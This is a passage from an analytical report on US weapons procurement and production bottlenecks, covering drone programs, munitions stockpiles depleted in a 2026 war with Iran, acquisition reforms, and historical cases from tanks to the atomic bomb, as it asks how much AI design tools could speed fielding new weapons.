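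Hicks and Sherman still regard Replicator as a success in a broader sense, because the next administration kept its core approach and funding. By late 2025, the portfolio had moved to a new group under U.S. Special Operations Command. Their argument is a reasonable defense of Replicator as a way to change the Pentagon, but it doesn't affect the number of systems delivered.

### Drone Dominance

The program that succeeded Replicator in buying cheap drones is much larger. In December 2025, the Pentagon announced that it would spend $1 billion over two years on "approximately 340,000" small attack drones, as quoted in TWZ's *Pentagon Launches $1B Program*. The Pentagon buys them at fixed prices under the other-transaction law. Military operators fly the companies' drones in four competitions, called Gauntlets, and the best performers in each win orders. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department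 asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the first phase was to produce 30,000 drones at $5,000 each. MeriTalk gave July 2026 as the delivery date.

The target soon shrank. Official testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) mentioned an intention to buy over 200,000 by January 2028, about 40 percent fewer than the original plan. The program's public tracker shows that orders and deliveries were also lower than planned.

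| Date in 2026 | Ordered | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| June | 20,000 | 2,960 shipped, of which the military had accepted 1,040 |
| July (original plan) | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| August 25 | 22,320 | 13,440 |

The June figures come from Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). That month, a Department of War official said the department had ordered 30,000 drones. The August figures come from *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). The winners were supposed to deliver all their drones within four and a half months. After more than five months, they had delivered 60 percent of them, and only three of the 11 companies had finished.

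Roblin blames a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese motors, batteries, chips and sensors that most small drones contain, and Western suppliers don't make enough substitutes. Russia and Ukraine, which use Chinese parts, build millions of similar drones a year. They are the closest comparison for Drone Dominance, although both are also fighting a major war. The comparison suggests that the United States has the designs and contracts for these drones but lacks the parts, which fits the bottleneck view well.

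Some procedural limits remain, however. The ban on Chinese parts is a rule that Congress could lift, but the military would then depend on its main rival for ammunition. The program's officials knew about the shortage and placed large orders partly to persuade companies to build more parts. Inspection was also slow for some makers. In late August, the military had yet to formally accept any drones from three of them, because of either faulty components or bureaucracy.

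Meanwhile, the drones improved quickly. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) quotes officials who said that only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometers in the first Gauntlet. About six months later, all 11 models in the long-distance trial reached 15 kilometers. The two groups are not quite comparable because the second trial had a separate category for long-range drones. Even so, designers seem to be improving these drones faster than factories can deliver them. AI might help most by redesigning a drone around whatever motors and chips are available, even if the new design flies no farther.

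The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 more drones from the second set of winners. To reach 200,000, the last two phases would have to supply nearly 120,000. The final Gauntlet is likely in the fall of 2027, so if its winners take as long to deliver as the first group did, many of their drones will arrive in 2028.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The current administration is trying to change the whole system at once. Its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 would replace the formal study that compares possible solutions before a program starts, and fit test plans to the size and type of program. Officials would manage groups of related weapons instead of single programs. The strategy also raises the possibility of a new path for complete "kill chains," the sensors, networks and weapons that a force needs to find and hit a target. This path might use commercial products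 to deliver them within 24 months of a commander's request. Related measures include the Barrier Removal Board, multiyear agreements with missile makers and a preference for the software pathway.

Some of this responds to the middle tier's problems. For instance, programs on that path would need plans for maturing their technologies. But the strategy also suggests that readiness reviews during rapid prototyping could look only at integration, meaning how well the parts work together. That makes sense when the parts already work, but for the 18 programs that started with immature technologies, it would have skipped the most important question, which was whether the parts themselves worked.

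Congress put parts of the reform into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The act requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that the system delivers quickly and reflects users' needs, and it favors competition and commercial products. It also requires each military department to set a standard approach to digital engineering, which could eventually make AI design tools easier to adopt. GAO expects the changes to have lasting effects but reported no measured results in July 2026. Such results were unlikely by then because a program that entered a five-year path in January 2026 has until 2031 to finish.

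The Pentagon already credits one success to its shift from multi-year development to what it calls "Warfighting Acquisition." In November 2026, it announced that its office for uncrewed systems had delivered more than 25,000 systems within the year to U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that over 24,000 were defenses against drones, about 1,300 were attack drones and just over 100 were vessels that operate on or under the sea.

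The deliveries are substantial, but the new rules are not the only cause. The war with Iran would have sped up purchases for the region under any system. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that the command announced its first squadron of attack drones on December 3, 2025, less than a month after the strategy came out. The squadron's drones must therefore have been designed and bought under the earlier rules.

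The Pentagon cut its acquisition staff at the same time as it introduced the reforms, which will also make the reforms' effects harder to measure. From January to June 2025, it approved more than 48,000 employees, 6.3 percent of its workforce, for a program that paid them to resign. In GAO's survey of 48 weapon programs, 37 reported staff reductions and 33 had difficulty hiring or keeping people. One program office lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them. Another said that a recruit from outside the government needs eight months to a year to be hired, get a security clearance, and learn enough to be useful.

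If programs slow down over the next few years, critics could blame the reforms when the cause was a shortage of people to carry them out. The opposite mistake, crediting the reforms when programs stay on schedule, is also possible because the remaining staff can hide the effect of the shortage for a while. In one office that lost seven civilians and could not replace them, the others have been working weekends to keep the program on schedule.

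## Production data: missiles, interceptors, warheads and ships

Companies redesign small drones every few months, so a late drone order may reflect a design problem as well as a shortage of parts. Shortages of older missiles are easier to interpret, because slow design is not the cause. The US Navy has had Tomahawk cruise missiles since the 1980s, and Lockheed Martin has been delivering the current Patriot interceptor for about ten years.

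### What the war with Iran used up

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, and the air campaign lasted 39 days before a ceasefire paused it. In April, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Last Rounds?* how many of each of seven important munitions the United States had owned and fired. The table gives the estimates for four of them, as summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026) and *Part 3* (2026). The last column is based on Park's May study.

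| Weapon | Use | Stock before the war | Fired in 39 days | Stock back to its prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 | Intercepts aircraft and missiles | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | After May 2029 |
| THAAD | Intercepts ballistic missiles, at greater heights | 360 | 190–290 | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | Hits ground targets from ships and submarines | Over 3,100 | Over 1,000 | Late 2030 |
| JASSM | Hits ground targets from aircraft | 4,400 | Over 1,100 | Within about a year |

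The recovery dates depend heavily on what the Pentagon ordered before the war. US forces fired slightly more JASSMs than Tomahawks, but the Air Force had been buying nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, while Tomahawk orders averaged 86 a year, so many JASSMs were already in production when the war began. Many PrSMs, by far the newest of these weapons, were also already in production. The Army started the war with about 90 PrSMs and fired 40 to 70, which Park expects it to replace within a few months.

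Fighting continued after the ceasefire, and later estimates show larger losses. In July, ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) reported a loss of Patriots well above the roughly one-half that CSIS had estimated in April. Park and a colleague updated the CSIS figures on November 10. According to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), an automated news summary, they found that two-thirds of the prewar Patriots, about half of the THAAD interceptors and about a third of the Tomahawks and JASSMs were gone.

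The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes spending for Congress, reached a similar result more simply, by comparing the reported use of missile defense interceptors with the total number the Pentagon had ever bought. Roll Call's *Iran war has cost $38 billion and counting, CBO says* (2026) quotes CBO's September finding that the United States had probably used between half and two-thirds of its interceptors since June 2025. CBO expected rebuilding the stockpile to take at least five years, even with faster purchases. CBO's estimate starts earlier than the CSIS one and includes a 12-day war in 2025, in which US forces reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors.

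CSIS judged that the United States still had enough missiles to keep fighting Iran, and that the main danger was a later war with China. The shortage may also have affected the Iran war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) cites a report that President Trump called off a major attack in July because of a lack of interceptors.

### Why the estimates differ

The Pentagon keeps its stock levels secret, so outsiders have to estimate them from budget documents and news reports. In July, another Washington think tank, JINSA, which supports close military ties with Israel, published *Arsenal of Procrastination* (Ruhe and Cicurel, 2026). It estimated that US forces had fired about 1,200 Patriots, 200 THAAD interceptors, 850 Tomahawks and 1,100 JASSMs.

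The Patriot and THAAD figures fall inside the CSIS ranges. The Tomahawk figure is lower, probably because it covers a shorter period. The Washington Post reported more than 850 launches in the first month, and CSIS later adopted a Wall Street Journal count of more than 1,000 up to the ceasefire.

The estimates differ most on the JASSM stock. Ruhe and Cicurel's figures imply about 2,600 missiles before the war, while the CSIS estimate is 4,400. The lower number covers only the extended-range version, and CSIS also includes the older, shorter-range one. The United States fired 42 percent of its JASSMs by Ruhe and Cicurel's count, or 25 percent by the CSIS count.

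Ruhe and Cicurel's figures imply a prewar stock of 384 THAAD interceptors, while CSIS puts it at 360. An earlier CSIS study, *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, counted 534 deliveries to the United States. Subtracting the 150 used in the 12-day war leaves exactly 384. CSIS also deducts 5 percent of deliveries for training and testing, which would lower the total to about 357.

The more important reason replacement times differ is the method of calculation. Ruhe and Cicurel divide the number fired by the production line's normal output, with one shift working five days a week. This gives 1.8 years for Patriot, 4.2 for THAAD and 3.4 each for Tomahawk and JASSM. Park instead uses the orders the Pentagon has placed or requested and the dates it expects delivery. Patriot takes longer by Park's method because the earlier orders were small, and the 2027 order, which is large enough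 to fill the gap, starts arriving only in May 2029.

Park's forecast that JASSM recovery will take no more than about a year looks optimistic unless a large batch of earlier orders arrives at once. Ruhe and Cicurel put the line's maximum output at 860 missiles a year, so producing 1,100 would take 15 months even at that rate. They expect deliveries to average about 370 a year through fiscal 2029, which would mean three years.

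### How long Patriot output would take to fill the gap

When the war began, Lockheed Martin was making about 600 of the current Patriot interceptors a year. The 1,060 to 1,430 fired in 39 days equal 1.8 to 2.4 years of total production at that rate.

That assumes the United States keeps every new missile, but about half go to allies, many of whom have also been waiting. Ukraine depends on Patriots against Russian ballistic missiles, and Saudi Arabia wants 730. With 300 missiles a year for American units, replacement would take 3.5 to 4.8 years. The US government could take a larger share, but allies might then buy elsewhere, as Switzerland has threatened to do.

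Production lead time determines how soon a larger order can increase deliveries. It doesn't have to be added to these totals, because missiles from earlier orders keep arriving while new ones are being built. If Congress votes money for more missiles after a war starts, they will probably arrive too late for that war.

If production reached 2,000 missiles a year, all for the United States, the same gap would close in six to nine months. This would require more factory capacity and enough orders to use it, but no change to the missile.

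### Why a finished design takes years to deliver

CSIS's August 2026 study *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* gives lead times of 25 to 51 months for the most advanced missiles and interceptors. The full wait is longer because officials need several months to negotiate a contract after Congress approves the money, and the factory takes about another year after the first delivery to finish the batch. For the JASSMs in the 2027 budget, Park gives six months for the contract, 36 months to the first missile and 11 months for the rest, for a total of 53 months.

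Some of this time goes into making parts. A guided missile needs a solid rocket motor, or a small jet engine in the case of cruise missiles like Tomahawk and JASSM. It may also need a seeker, the sensor in its nose that finds the target. Workers have to cast the motor's propellant, let it cure and inspect it for cracks, which can make the motor burst. Seekers need specialized electronics and careful calibration. Often only one company makes a part, so a missile maker that wants more can't buy it elsewhere. Ruhe and Cicurel say that a new supplier of an important component currently needs years of testing and certification before the military will accept its parts, and that new welders, machinists and ordnance technicians also take years to train.

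The Pentagon wanted the defense industry to shrink. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* describes a 1993 dinner at which the deputy secretary of defense told defense executives to merge or find other business. The number of main contractors fell from 51 to five. The remaining companies set up their factories for efficient peacetime production because the Pentagon regarded spare capacity as waste.

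Unsteady orders made matters worse. The United States bought more than 100 THAAD interceptors a year in 2018 and 2019 but only 37 in 2026. American stocks received no new ones for years after mid-2023 because the production line's output went to foreign customers such as Saudi Arabia. After the war, officials brought American deliveries forward. The price of one version of the SM-3, a ship-launched interceptor, rose from about $9 million to nearly $24 million while the Pentagon wavered over whether to keep buying it. A supplier whose orders rise and fall like this has little reason to build a second production line.

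CSIS reports that the first missile delivery used to take about 24 months and now takes 36 or more because orders have exceeded capacity. If the missiles have not become harder to build, a third or more of the current wait is probably time spent in a queue. More capacity would shorten the queue, but shortening the remaining 24 months or so would require faster work in the factory or at its suppliers.

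The factories had spare capacity before the war. The 2026 budget funded 341 Patriot interceptors, when one shift could make 650 a year, and 64 Tomahawks, against a normal capacity of 250. Foreign orders filled some of the difference for Patriot. Munitions tend to lose out to ships and aircraft in the budget because ships and aircraft are visible for 30 years, while a missile sits in a bunker until there is a war. Congress could therefore have avoided part of the shortage by funding more orders from existing factories. This still supports the bottleneck view, which includes funding among the later stages, but it weakens any claim that the limit is purely physical.

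These figures also exaggerate how much production matters to fielding a new weapon, because they cover only finished designs and so leave out the years of development. A lead time of 25 to 51 months is between a sixth and just over a third of the 12-year average cycle time. Development usually takes longer than production when a country wants a weapon it has never had, while a country restocking a weapon it has run out of waits almost entirely on production.

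### What the 2026 agreements promise

In January 2026, the Pentagon began signing "framework agreements" with missile makers. These set out how much the government plans to buy for up to seven years, to give companies a reason to build factories in advance.

| Weapon | Annual capacity before | Annual capacity promised |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 | About 600 | 2,000 by 2030 |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 |
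| Tomahawk | 600 at most, with under 200 actually made | Over 1,000 |

Faster production could cut years from the time needed to build up interceptor stocks. Ruhe and Cicurel calculate that the United States needs 700 THAAD interceptors to fight China and a smaller power at the same time and still have a reserve, which is 516 more than they think it has. One shift at the existing plant makes 48 a year, so filling that gap would take almost 11 years. At 400 a year, it would take less than 16 months if none went abroad. The Payne Institute's *Iran War Supplemental* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate of three to eight years just to replace the THAAD interceptors used in the war, even at faster production rates.

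A framework agreement doesn't provide money. The August study found that 92 percent of the Patriot interceptors requested for 2027 depended on a separate spending bill whose passage was uncertain. But firmer commitments have followed. Lockheed Martin received a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to triple Patriot production by 2030, and another worth up to $35 billion for THAAD. RTX, which makes the Tomahawk, signed a contract for $22.9 billion.

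The companies are also spending their own money. Lockheed Martin has committed more than $9 billion to expansion, including a new center in Camden, Arkansas, and L3Harris has pledged more than $1 billion for a rocket motor site in Virginia. Capital spending by the publicly traded companies with agreements was 31 percent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That figure includes some spending on civilian work, because companies such as Boeing and RTX don't report spending on their munitions plants separately.

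Even with the money, expanding Patriot production will take about four years from the first agreements. AI might help run the new plants, but they still need buildings, machines, trained workers and three times as many motors and seekers.

### Submarines, destroyers and plutonium pits

Warships take longer to build than missiles, and the shortage of workers is more obvious. The Virginia-class attack submarine is a fair test of production because the first one entered service in 2004, although later versions needed some redesign. The US Navy has ordered about two a year since 2011. In the early 2020s, the two yards that build them were completing the equivalent of about 1.2 a year, so the backlog was growing by about 0.8 boats a year. The United States has also agreed to sell several to Australia, which would require building about 2.3 a year in total.

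A Navy review in April 2024 found recent Virginia-class submarines running two to three years late. Labor is one of the main reasons. A Navy official told Congress in 2025 that half or more of new workers in the most important shipyard trades left within their first year. At that rate, a yard has to train at least two welders to keep one, and the experienced workers who teach them have less time to build submarines. The two yards that build the Virginia class are also building the late Columbia-class submarines, which have priority for people and parts.

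Technical problems explain less of the shortfall in destroyers. The first Arleigh Burke-class ship entered service in 1991, and the yards still deliver fewer than the two a year that the Navy usually wants. The Navy has since added new radars and electrical systems to the class, but it has not had to redesign the whole ship, as it nearly did with the Constellation frigate.

China builds far more ships than the United States. A 2023 slide from the US Office of Naval Intelligence put Chinese shipbuilding capacity at about 23 million tons a year and American capacity at less than 100,000 tons, a ratio of over 200 to one. Most of that capacity is for merchant ships, so the ratio greatly exaggerates China's advantage in warships. It better indicates how many docks, welders and engine makers each navy could draw on in a long war. A 2024 CSIS count found that four large Chinese yards produced 39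 warships between 2019 and 2023, or nearly eight a year. None of the four is China's main yard for nuclear submarines, and the American disadvantage in those submarines is probably smaller. An AI tool that gave the US Navy a better destroyer design would do little to close these gaps unless the new ship took fewer hours of skilled labor to build.

Nuclear warhead production has an even narrower bottleneck in the plutonium pit, the metal core whose compression starts a warhead's explosion. American designers have known how to make pits since the 1940s, and a plant in Colorado made them in large numbers until 1989. US law calls for at least 80 a year by 2030. In 2018 the government announced a plan to make 30 a year at Los Alamos in New Mexico and 50 at a site in South Carolina, but officials have since acknowledged that they will miss the date. Los Alamos completed the first pit under the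 plan that was suitable for the stockpile in October 2024. The work requires sealed workspaces, secure buildings and people trained to handle a toxic, radioactive metal, and inspectors have to certify each step. Existing warheads contain usable pits, so the United States is in no danger of running out soon. But a warhead design that needed a new pit would have to wait for capacity at these few facilities.

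### Designing weapons that are easier to build

The best reply to this evidence is that factories are slow because of the designs they are given. The August CSIS study describes the Pentagon's advanced missiles as "built for performance and not designed or funded for production at scale." If that is right, the years-long wait for a Patriot is partly the result of design decisions made decades ago, and better design tools could prevent the next shortage even if they can't fix this one.

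The Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, is the best American evidence for this view. It is a one-way attack drone with a range of about 500 miles, and it went from concept to development in 18 months. CSIS put its price at $35,000 in April and $55,000 in August. The United States first used it in combat against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose command ran the campaign, told senators that it had "flipped the cost curve" by making Iran use more expensive weapons against it. The Pentagon has not released a full assessment of its performance.

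LUCAS is a copy of an Iranian drone, the Shahed-136, so its designers began with a weapon that already worked and that a country under sanctions could build. The program's speed is therefore weak evidence for what a design tool could do with a new idea. The drone also carries only 40 pounds of explosives, while a JASSM delivers a 1,000-pound payload for $2.6 million. Twenty-five LUCAS drones carry the same weight for about $1.4 million. The military could buy 47 of them for the price of one JASSM and would deliver more weight if more than 25 got through. That seems likely against weak air defenses but is much less certain against China's. Even in large numbers, 40-pound warheads cannot destroy a deep bunker.

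LUCAS is cheap, but CSIS reports that US forces had too few to match the salvos Iran was launching.

Merops, an interceptor drone from the American-owned company Perennial Autonomy, was further along because Ukraine had already used it in battle. The Army secretary told Congress in April 2026 that the service had bought 13,000 to defend against Shahed drones. Each costs less than $10,000, so the whole purchase costs no more than about 33 Patriot interceptors. The figure counts purchases rather than deliveries, but it is far more than a traditional missile line could supply in a year.

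But Merops can't replace Patriot. CSIS finds no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Standard Missiles against ballistic missiles. It also says US forces seldom fired their most expensive interceptors at cheap drones during the war, and more often used guns or air-to-air missiles costing up to $1 million each. A larger supply of Merops would therefore have saved many air-to-air missiles but few Patriots.

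Low-cost cruise missiles are closer to replacing a scarce weapon, but in late 2026 most were still only planned. Under one agreement signed in May, Anduril, a newer defense company, is due to deliver its first 1,000 ground-launched Barracuda-500M missiles in 2027. The wider program calls for about 10,000 missiles from several companies by the start of 2030. The Air Force wants more than 27,000 low-cost air-launched missiles over five years, starting with 1,000 in 2027 and more than 5,000 in 2028.

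If Anduril keeps to its schedule, the first missiles will arrive 8 to 19 months after the agreement, compared with 34 months from contract to first delivery for a Tomahawk. That would be strong evidence for the reply, since both weapons come from the same country and have to satisfy the same government. The comparison slightly favors Anduril, because it had developed its missile before it signed. The missile is also smaller, with an advertised payload of 100 pounds or more, about a tenth of what a JASSM carries.

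The newer companies have not yet shown they can build complex missiles in such numbers. CSIS warns that they will need more factory space and fewer supply bottlenecks. The late deliveries under Drone Dominance show how quickly shortages of motors and chips can delay even a simple weapon. Designing around one scarce part can create a shortage of another if every company chooses the same substitute.

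The Army is trying to avoid relying on single suppliers in its own program for an interceptor costing under $1 million. It is dividing the missile into sections and buying the rights to their designs, so that it can give the work to more than one manufacturer. This has to happen early, while engineers can still decide where one section ends and the next begins. The Army planned its first live-fire demonstrations for the fall of 2026.

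The hardest case is a cheap interceptor for ballistic missiles, because this is where the United States has its worst shortage and no substitute. The Missile Defense Agency wants one for less than $750,000, compared with $15.5 million for a THAAD interceptor. Lockheed Martin has announced a version of the Patriot interceptor that it expects to cost less than half as much as the current one, which costs about $3.9 million. A lower price would let the Army order more, but the missiles would arrive sooner only if the new version also needed fewer of the motors, seekers and hours of skilled labor that limit production today.

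## Historical case studies: when armed forces had the weapon but not the means to use it

Armies and navies have sometimes owned a new weapon for more than 20 years before using it to full effect. By contrast, the United States used the atomic bomb in war in 1945, three weeks after first testing one.

### Why adoption can take longer than invention

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change its recruiting, training and operations. Together these make up its *adoption capacity*. His article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) adds that change is hardest when it alters what a service sees as its main task or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an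 air force. Every European country had railroads, rifles and the telegraph by the mid-19th century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move forces quickly.

Horowitz also expects technology with a civilian market to spread faster than purely military technology such as stealth. If AI design tools are mostly commercial, several countries will have good ones, and the gains will probably depend more on adoption capacity than on which country had them first.

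*Winning the Next War* (Rosen, 1994) examines innovation within the armed services, mainly in American policy between 1905 and 1960. Rosen finds that peacetime innovation is slow but often successful. In Rosen's account, it begins when respected senior officers form a new idea of how to win wars. They then work out the tasks it requires and create a promotion path for officers who master them. This last step is hard to hurry because a lieutenant needs many years to become an admiral. In wartime, Rosen argues, a service has to learn what to measure before it can tell whether a new method works, and it often learns too late to affect the outcome much.

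According to Steckler's summary, Jeffrey Ding argues in his work on the "innovation fallacy" that countries gain a transformative military advantage by spreading a technology widely, and that inventing it is not enough.

Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex since the early 1900s that copying them no longer saves much time or money. Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, the first battleship armed mainly with big guns, in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship less than three years later. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis give jet engines as an example of modern weapons' complexity, because even a 0.1 percent chance of failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine.

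China has since built hundreds of J-20 stealth fighters, so its difficulties were not permanent. But Dwyer and colleagues estimate that the J-20 took about 16 years to field. The American F-22 took about 14 years from the start of full development. The two figures may count from different stages, but copying does not seem to have saved China much time.

The Gillis' theory fits the bottleneck view less well than the other three. If the hard part of building a jet engine is engineering knowledge, AI might supply some of it and help lagging countries catch up. AI would help less if that knowledge were mainly the practical skill of the people who cast turbine blades.

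### Tanks

British officials set up a committee to develop the tank in February 1915, and tanks went into combat in September 1916, only 19 months later. They moved at walking pace, and many broke down before they reached the German trenches. The British army first used them in large numbers at Cambrai in November 1917. At Amiens in August 1918, it combined more than 400 of them with infantry, artillery and aircraft.

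Rosen attributes much of the early delay to how the army judged success. Its commanders recognized the tank's value only when they began judging attacks by how efficiently they used manpower, and they had no central organization for learning lessons and spreading them.

Germany, which the Versailles treaty had barred from owning tanks, formed its first three armored divisions in October 1935. In May 1940, almost 24 years after tanks first went into combat, these and newer divisions broke through the French line and reached the Channel coast ten days after the offensive began.

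France had about 3,200 tanks, and the British and Belgians had several hundred more, against roughly 2,500 in the German attack. About 60 percent of the German tanks were light models armed with machine guns or a 20 mm cannon. The heaviest modern French tank had armor up to 60 mm thick, which the standard German 37 mm gun could rarely pierce from the front.

The German army kept its tanks together in divisions with their own motorized infantry, artillery and engineers. France had begun forming light mechanized divisions in the 1930s, but it spread many of its tanks among the infantry and did not form its first heavy armored divisions until January 1940.

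The Germans also had better equipment in some respects. Most of their tanks had radios, and their medium tanks had three-man turrets. In most French tanks, the commander was alone in the turret and had to load and fire the gun while directing the crew. German aircraft also dominated the sky over the breakthrough. It is therefore too simple to say that France had better weapons and Germany had better doctrine. The French army's doctrine had also shaped its equipment, since designers had built its tanks to accompany infantry.

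The 19 months before first combat were about 6 percent of the time from the committee to the fall of France. By Amdahl's formula, instant design would have made the whole process only 1.07 times faster. This calculation understates design's share of the time, however, because designers kept working during the 24 years after 1916. A tank that moved at walking pace could never have reached the Channel in ten days, whatever its army's doctrine. The German method needed faster engines, stronger tracks and compact radios.

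### Aircraft carriers

The British navy completed HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in September 1918. Horowitz says that British officers, who were the best in the world at using battleships, at first saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter aircraft for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. This account is broadly right but leaves out some early British ideas about using carriers to attack. In July 1918, seven fighters from HMS Furious attacked an airship base and destroyed two German airships.

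American naval aviation fits Rosen's theory of promotion well. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the US Navy's aviation bureau from 1921, supported a course that qualified older officers as aviation observers. From 1926, the law reserved command of carriers for officers with aviation qualifications. Ambitious captains therefore had a reason to learn to fly, and William Halsey, later one of the best-known admirals of the Second World War, earned his pilot's wings at 52. In Britain, the air force controlled naval aircraft for most of the interwar period, so an officer who specialized in them was less likely to command a fleet.

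The US Navy also learned from games and exercises. In 1929, aircraft from the carrier Saratoga made a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal. In lectures on innovation between the wars, the historian Williamson Murray (2004) stresses the intellectual effort of preparing for war in peacetime.

By 1940, Britain had lost its early lead in equipment. Its newest carrier, HMS Illustrious, had an armored deck but carried about 36 aircraft, fewer than half as many as the largest American carriers. Its main strike aircraft, the Swordfish, was a slow biplane, while Japan was introducing the Zero, probably the best carrier fighter in the world. Still, in November 1940, 21 Swordfish from Illustrious attacked the Italian fleet in harbor at Taranto and put three battleships out of action. Japan grouped its carriers into a single fleet in April 1941 and sent six of them to attack Pearl Harbor that December,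 23 years after Britain completed Argus.

As with tanks, part of the delay was the time it took to develop better machines. The fighters from Furious carried two 50-pound bombs each. A Japanese torpedo bomber at Pearl Harbor carried a weapon of about 1,800 pounds, which could sink or cripple a battleship.

Navies that turned to carriers later had modern aircraft from the start but still found carrier warfare difficult. Horowitz reports that the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt it and failed. By 2018, China had been working on it for two decades and was only beginning to do it well, though in 2025 its navy launched stealth fighters by catapult from its third carrier. A better aircraft design can't replace the practice needed to run a flight deck and coordinate it with the rest of a fleet.

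### Radar and British air defense

Radar became useful much sooner. In February 1935, British scientists showed that they could detect a bomber by the radio waves it reflected. By July 1940, when the Battle of Britain began, a chain of coastal stations was giving the air force early warning of German raids.

A radar station alone could not stop a bomber. Operators telephoned their readings to a central room, where staff compared reports, removed duplicates and estimated the size and direction of each raid. They passed the result to regional control rooms, where controllers decided which squadrons to send and guided the pilots by radio. Human observers tracked the raids once they crossed the coast, because the radars faced out to sea. This system let fighters wait on the ground until there was a raid to meet, which saved fuel and reduced pilot fatigue.

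Much of the system was older than radar. London had a network of observers and plotting rooms by the end of the First World War, and Rosen argues that this kind of groundwork made radar easy to absorb. In 1936 the air force began practicing interceptions with simulated radar reports, months before it took over the first station. Even so, British pilots shot down two of their own fighters after a false alarm in September 1939.

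Radar without such a system was much less useful. At Pearl Harbor, two American soldiers detected the Japanese aircraft more than 130 miles away, about 50 minutes before the attack. They telephoned the information center, but most of its staff had left, and the officer on duty assumed the aircraft were American bombers due that morning. In 1940 Germany had a radar that was in some ways more advanced than Britain's, but it had no comparable national network because its air force had concentrated on attack.

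The British case also partly supports the view that design can be the slow step. Before radar, the country's best long-range warning came from large concrete mirrors that focused engine noise, and they gave only a few minutes' notice of a fast bomber. The air force had much of the organization it needed but lacked the sensor. If radar had come two or three years later, that organization would have been far less useful in 1940. A design tool that brought radar forward might have brought effective air defense forward by nearly as much.

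### The atomic bomb

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb program, the Manhattan Project, in the summer of 1942. It tested a bomb on July 16, 1945, and used two against Japan the next month, about three years after the crash program began. The bombs destroyed much of Hiroshima on August 6 and much of Nagasaki on August 9, killing more than 100,000 people. Japan announced its surrender on August 15. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to that decision, because the Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan.

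Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into making the nuclear material. The project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, accounted for about 63 percent of that, and the plutonium site at Hanford, Washington, for 21 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for about 4 percent, and other research and development for another 4 percent.

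The cost of a step is a poor guide to how long it takes, though. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another. Its design was essentially complete by early 1945, but Oak Ridge had not yet produced enough uranium, so finishing the design sooner would not have made the bomb ready sooner. Design came closer to delaying the plutonium bomb. In 1944, scientists found that the same method would not work with plutonium from a reactor, so Los Alamos had to reorganize around a much harder one, which squeezed the metal with explosives. The new design and the first usable quantities of plutonium were ready at about the same time, in the summer of 1945.

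Production was the bottleneck, but part of it was a design problem. One plant at Oak Ridge separated uranium by pumping a corrosive gas through very fine barriers, and engineers struggled for years to make a barrier that worked. Modern design tools might have saved more time there than at Los Alamos.

A single specially trained bomber group could deliver the atomic bomb, so most of the Army did not have to change. In Horowitz's terms, the bomb required a great deal of money but little reorganization, while aircraft carriers required a great deal of both.

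According to Steckler, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire. The bomber first flew in combat in June 1944. Its crews had poor results from high-altitude precision bombing over Japan, and their commanders switched to low-level night attacks with firebombs in March 1945.

A nuclear force also took much longer to build than a nuclear bomb. *Cavalry to Computer*, an article in The National Interest, estimates that nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and the matching doctrine and organizations took roughly 15 years to emerge, and that the change from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships with turbine engines took about half a century.

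### German jets and rockets

The Messerschmitt Me 262 was one of the most advanced weapons of the Second World War, but it had little effect on the outcome. It first flew on jet power in July 1942 and first fought in July 1944. It could outrun every Allied fighter. German factories built about 1,400, but only a fraction were ever available for combat at once.

The engine was the main cause of delay. Germany was short of nickel, chromium and other metals that withstand heat, so engineers redesigned the engine to use less of them. Factories could then make it in quantity, but it often needed an overhaul or replacement after 10 to 25 hours of flight. By then, Germany was also running out of fuel and trained pilots. A better engine design in 1942 might have brought jets into service many months earlier, but it would not have solved the fuel shortage.

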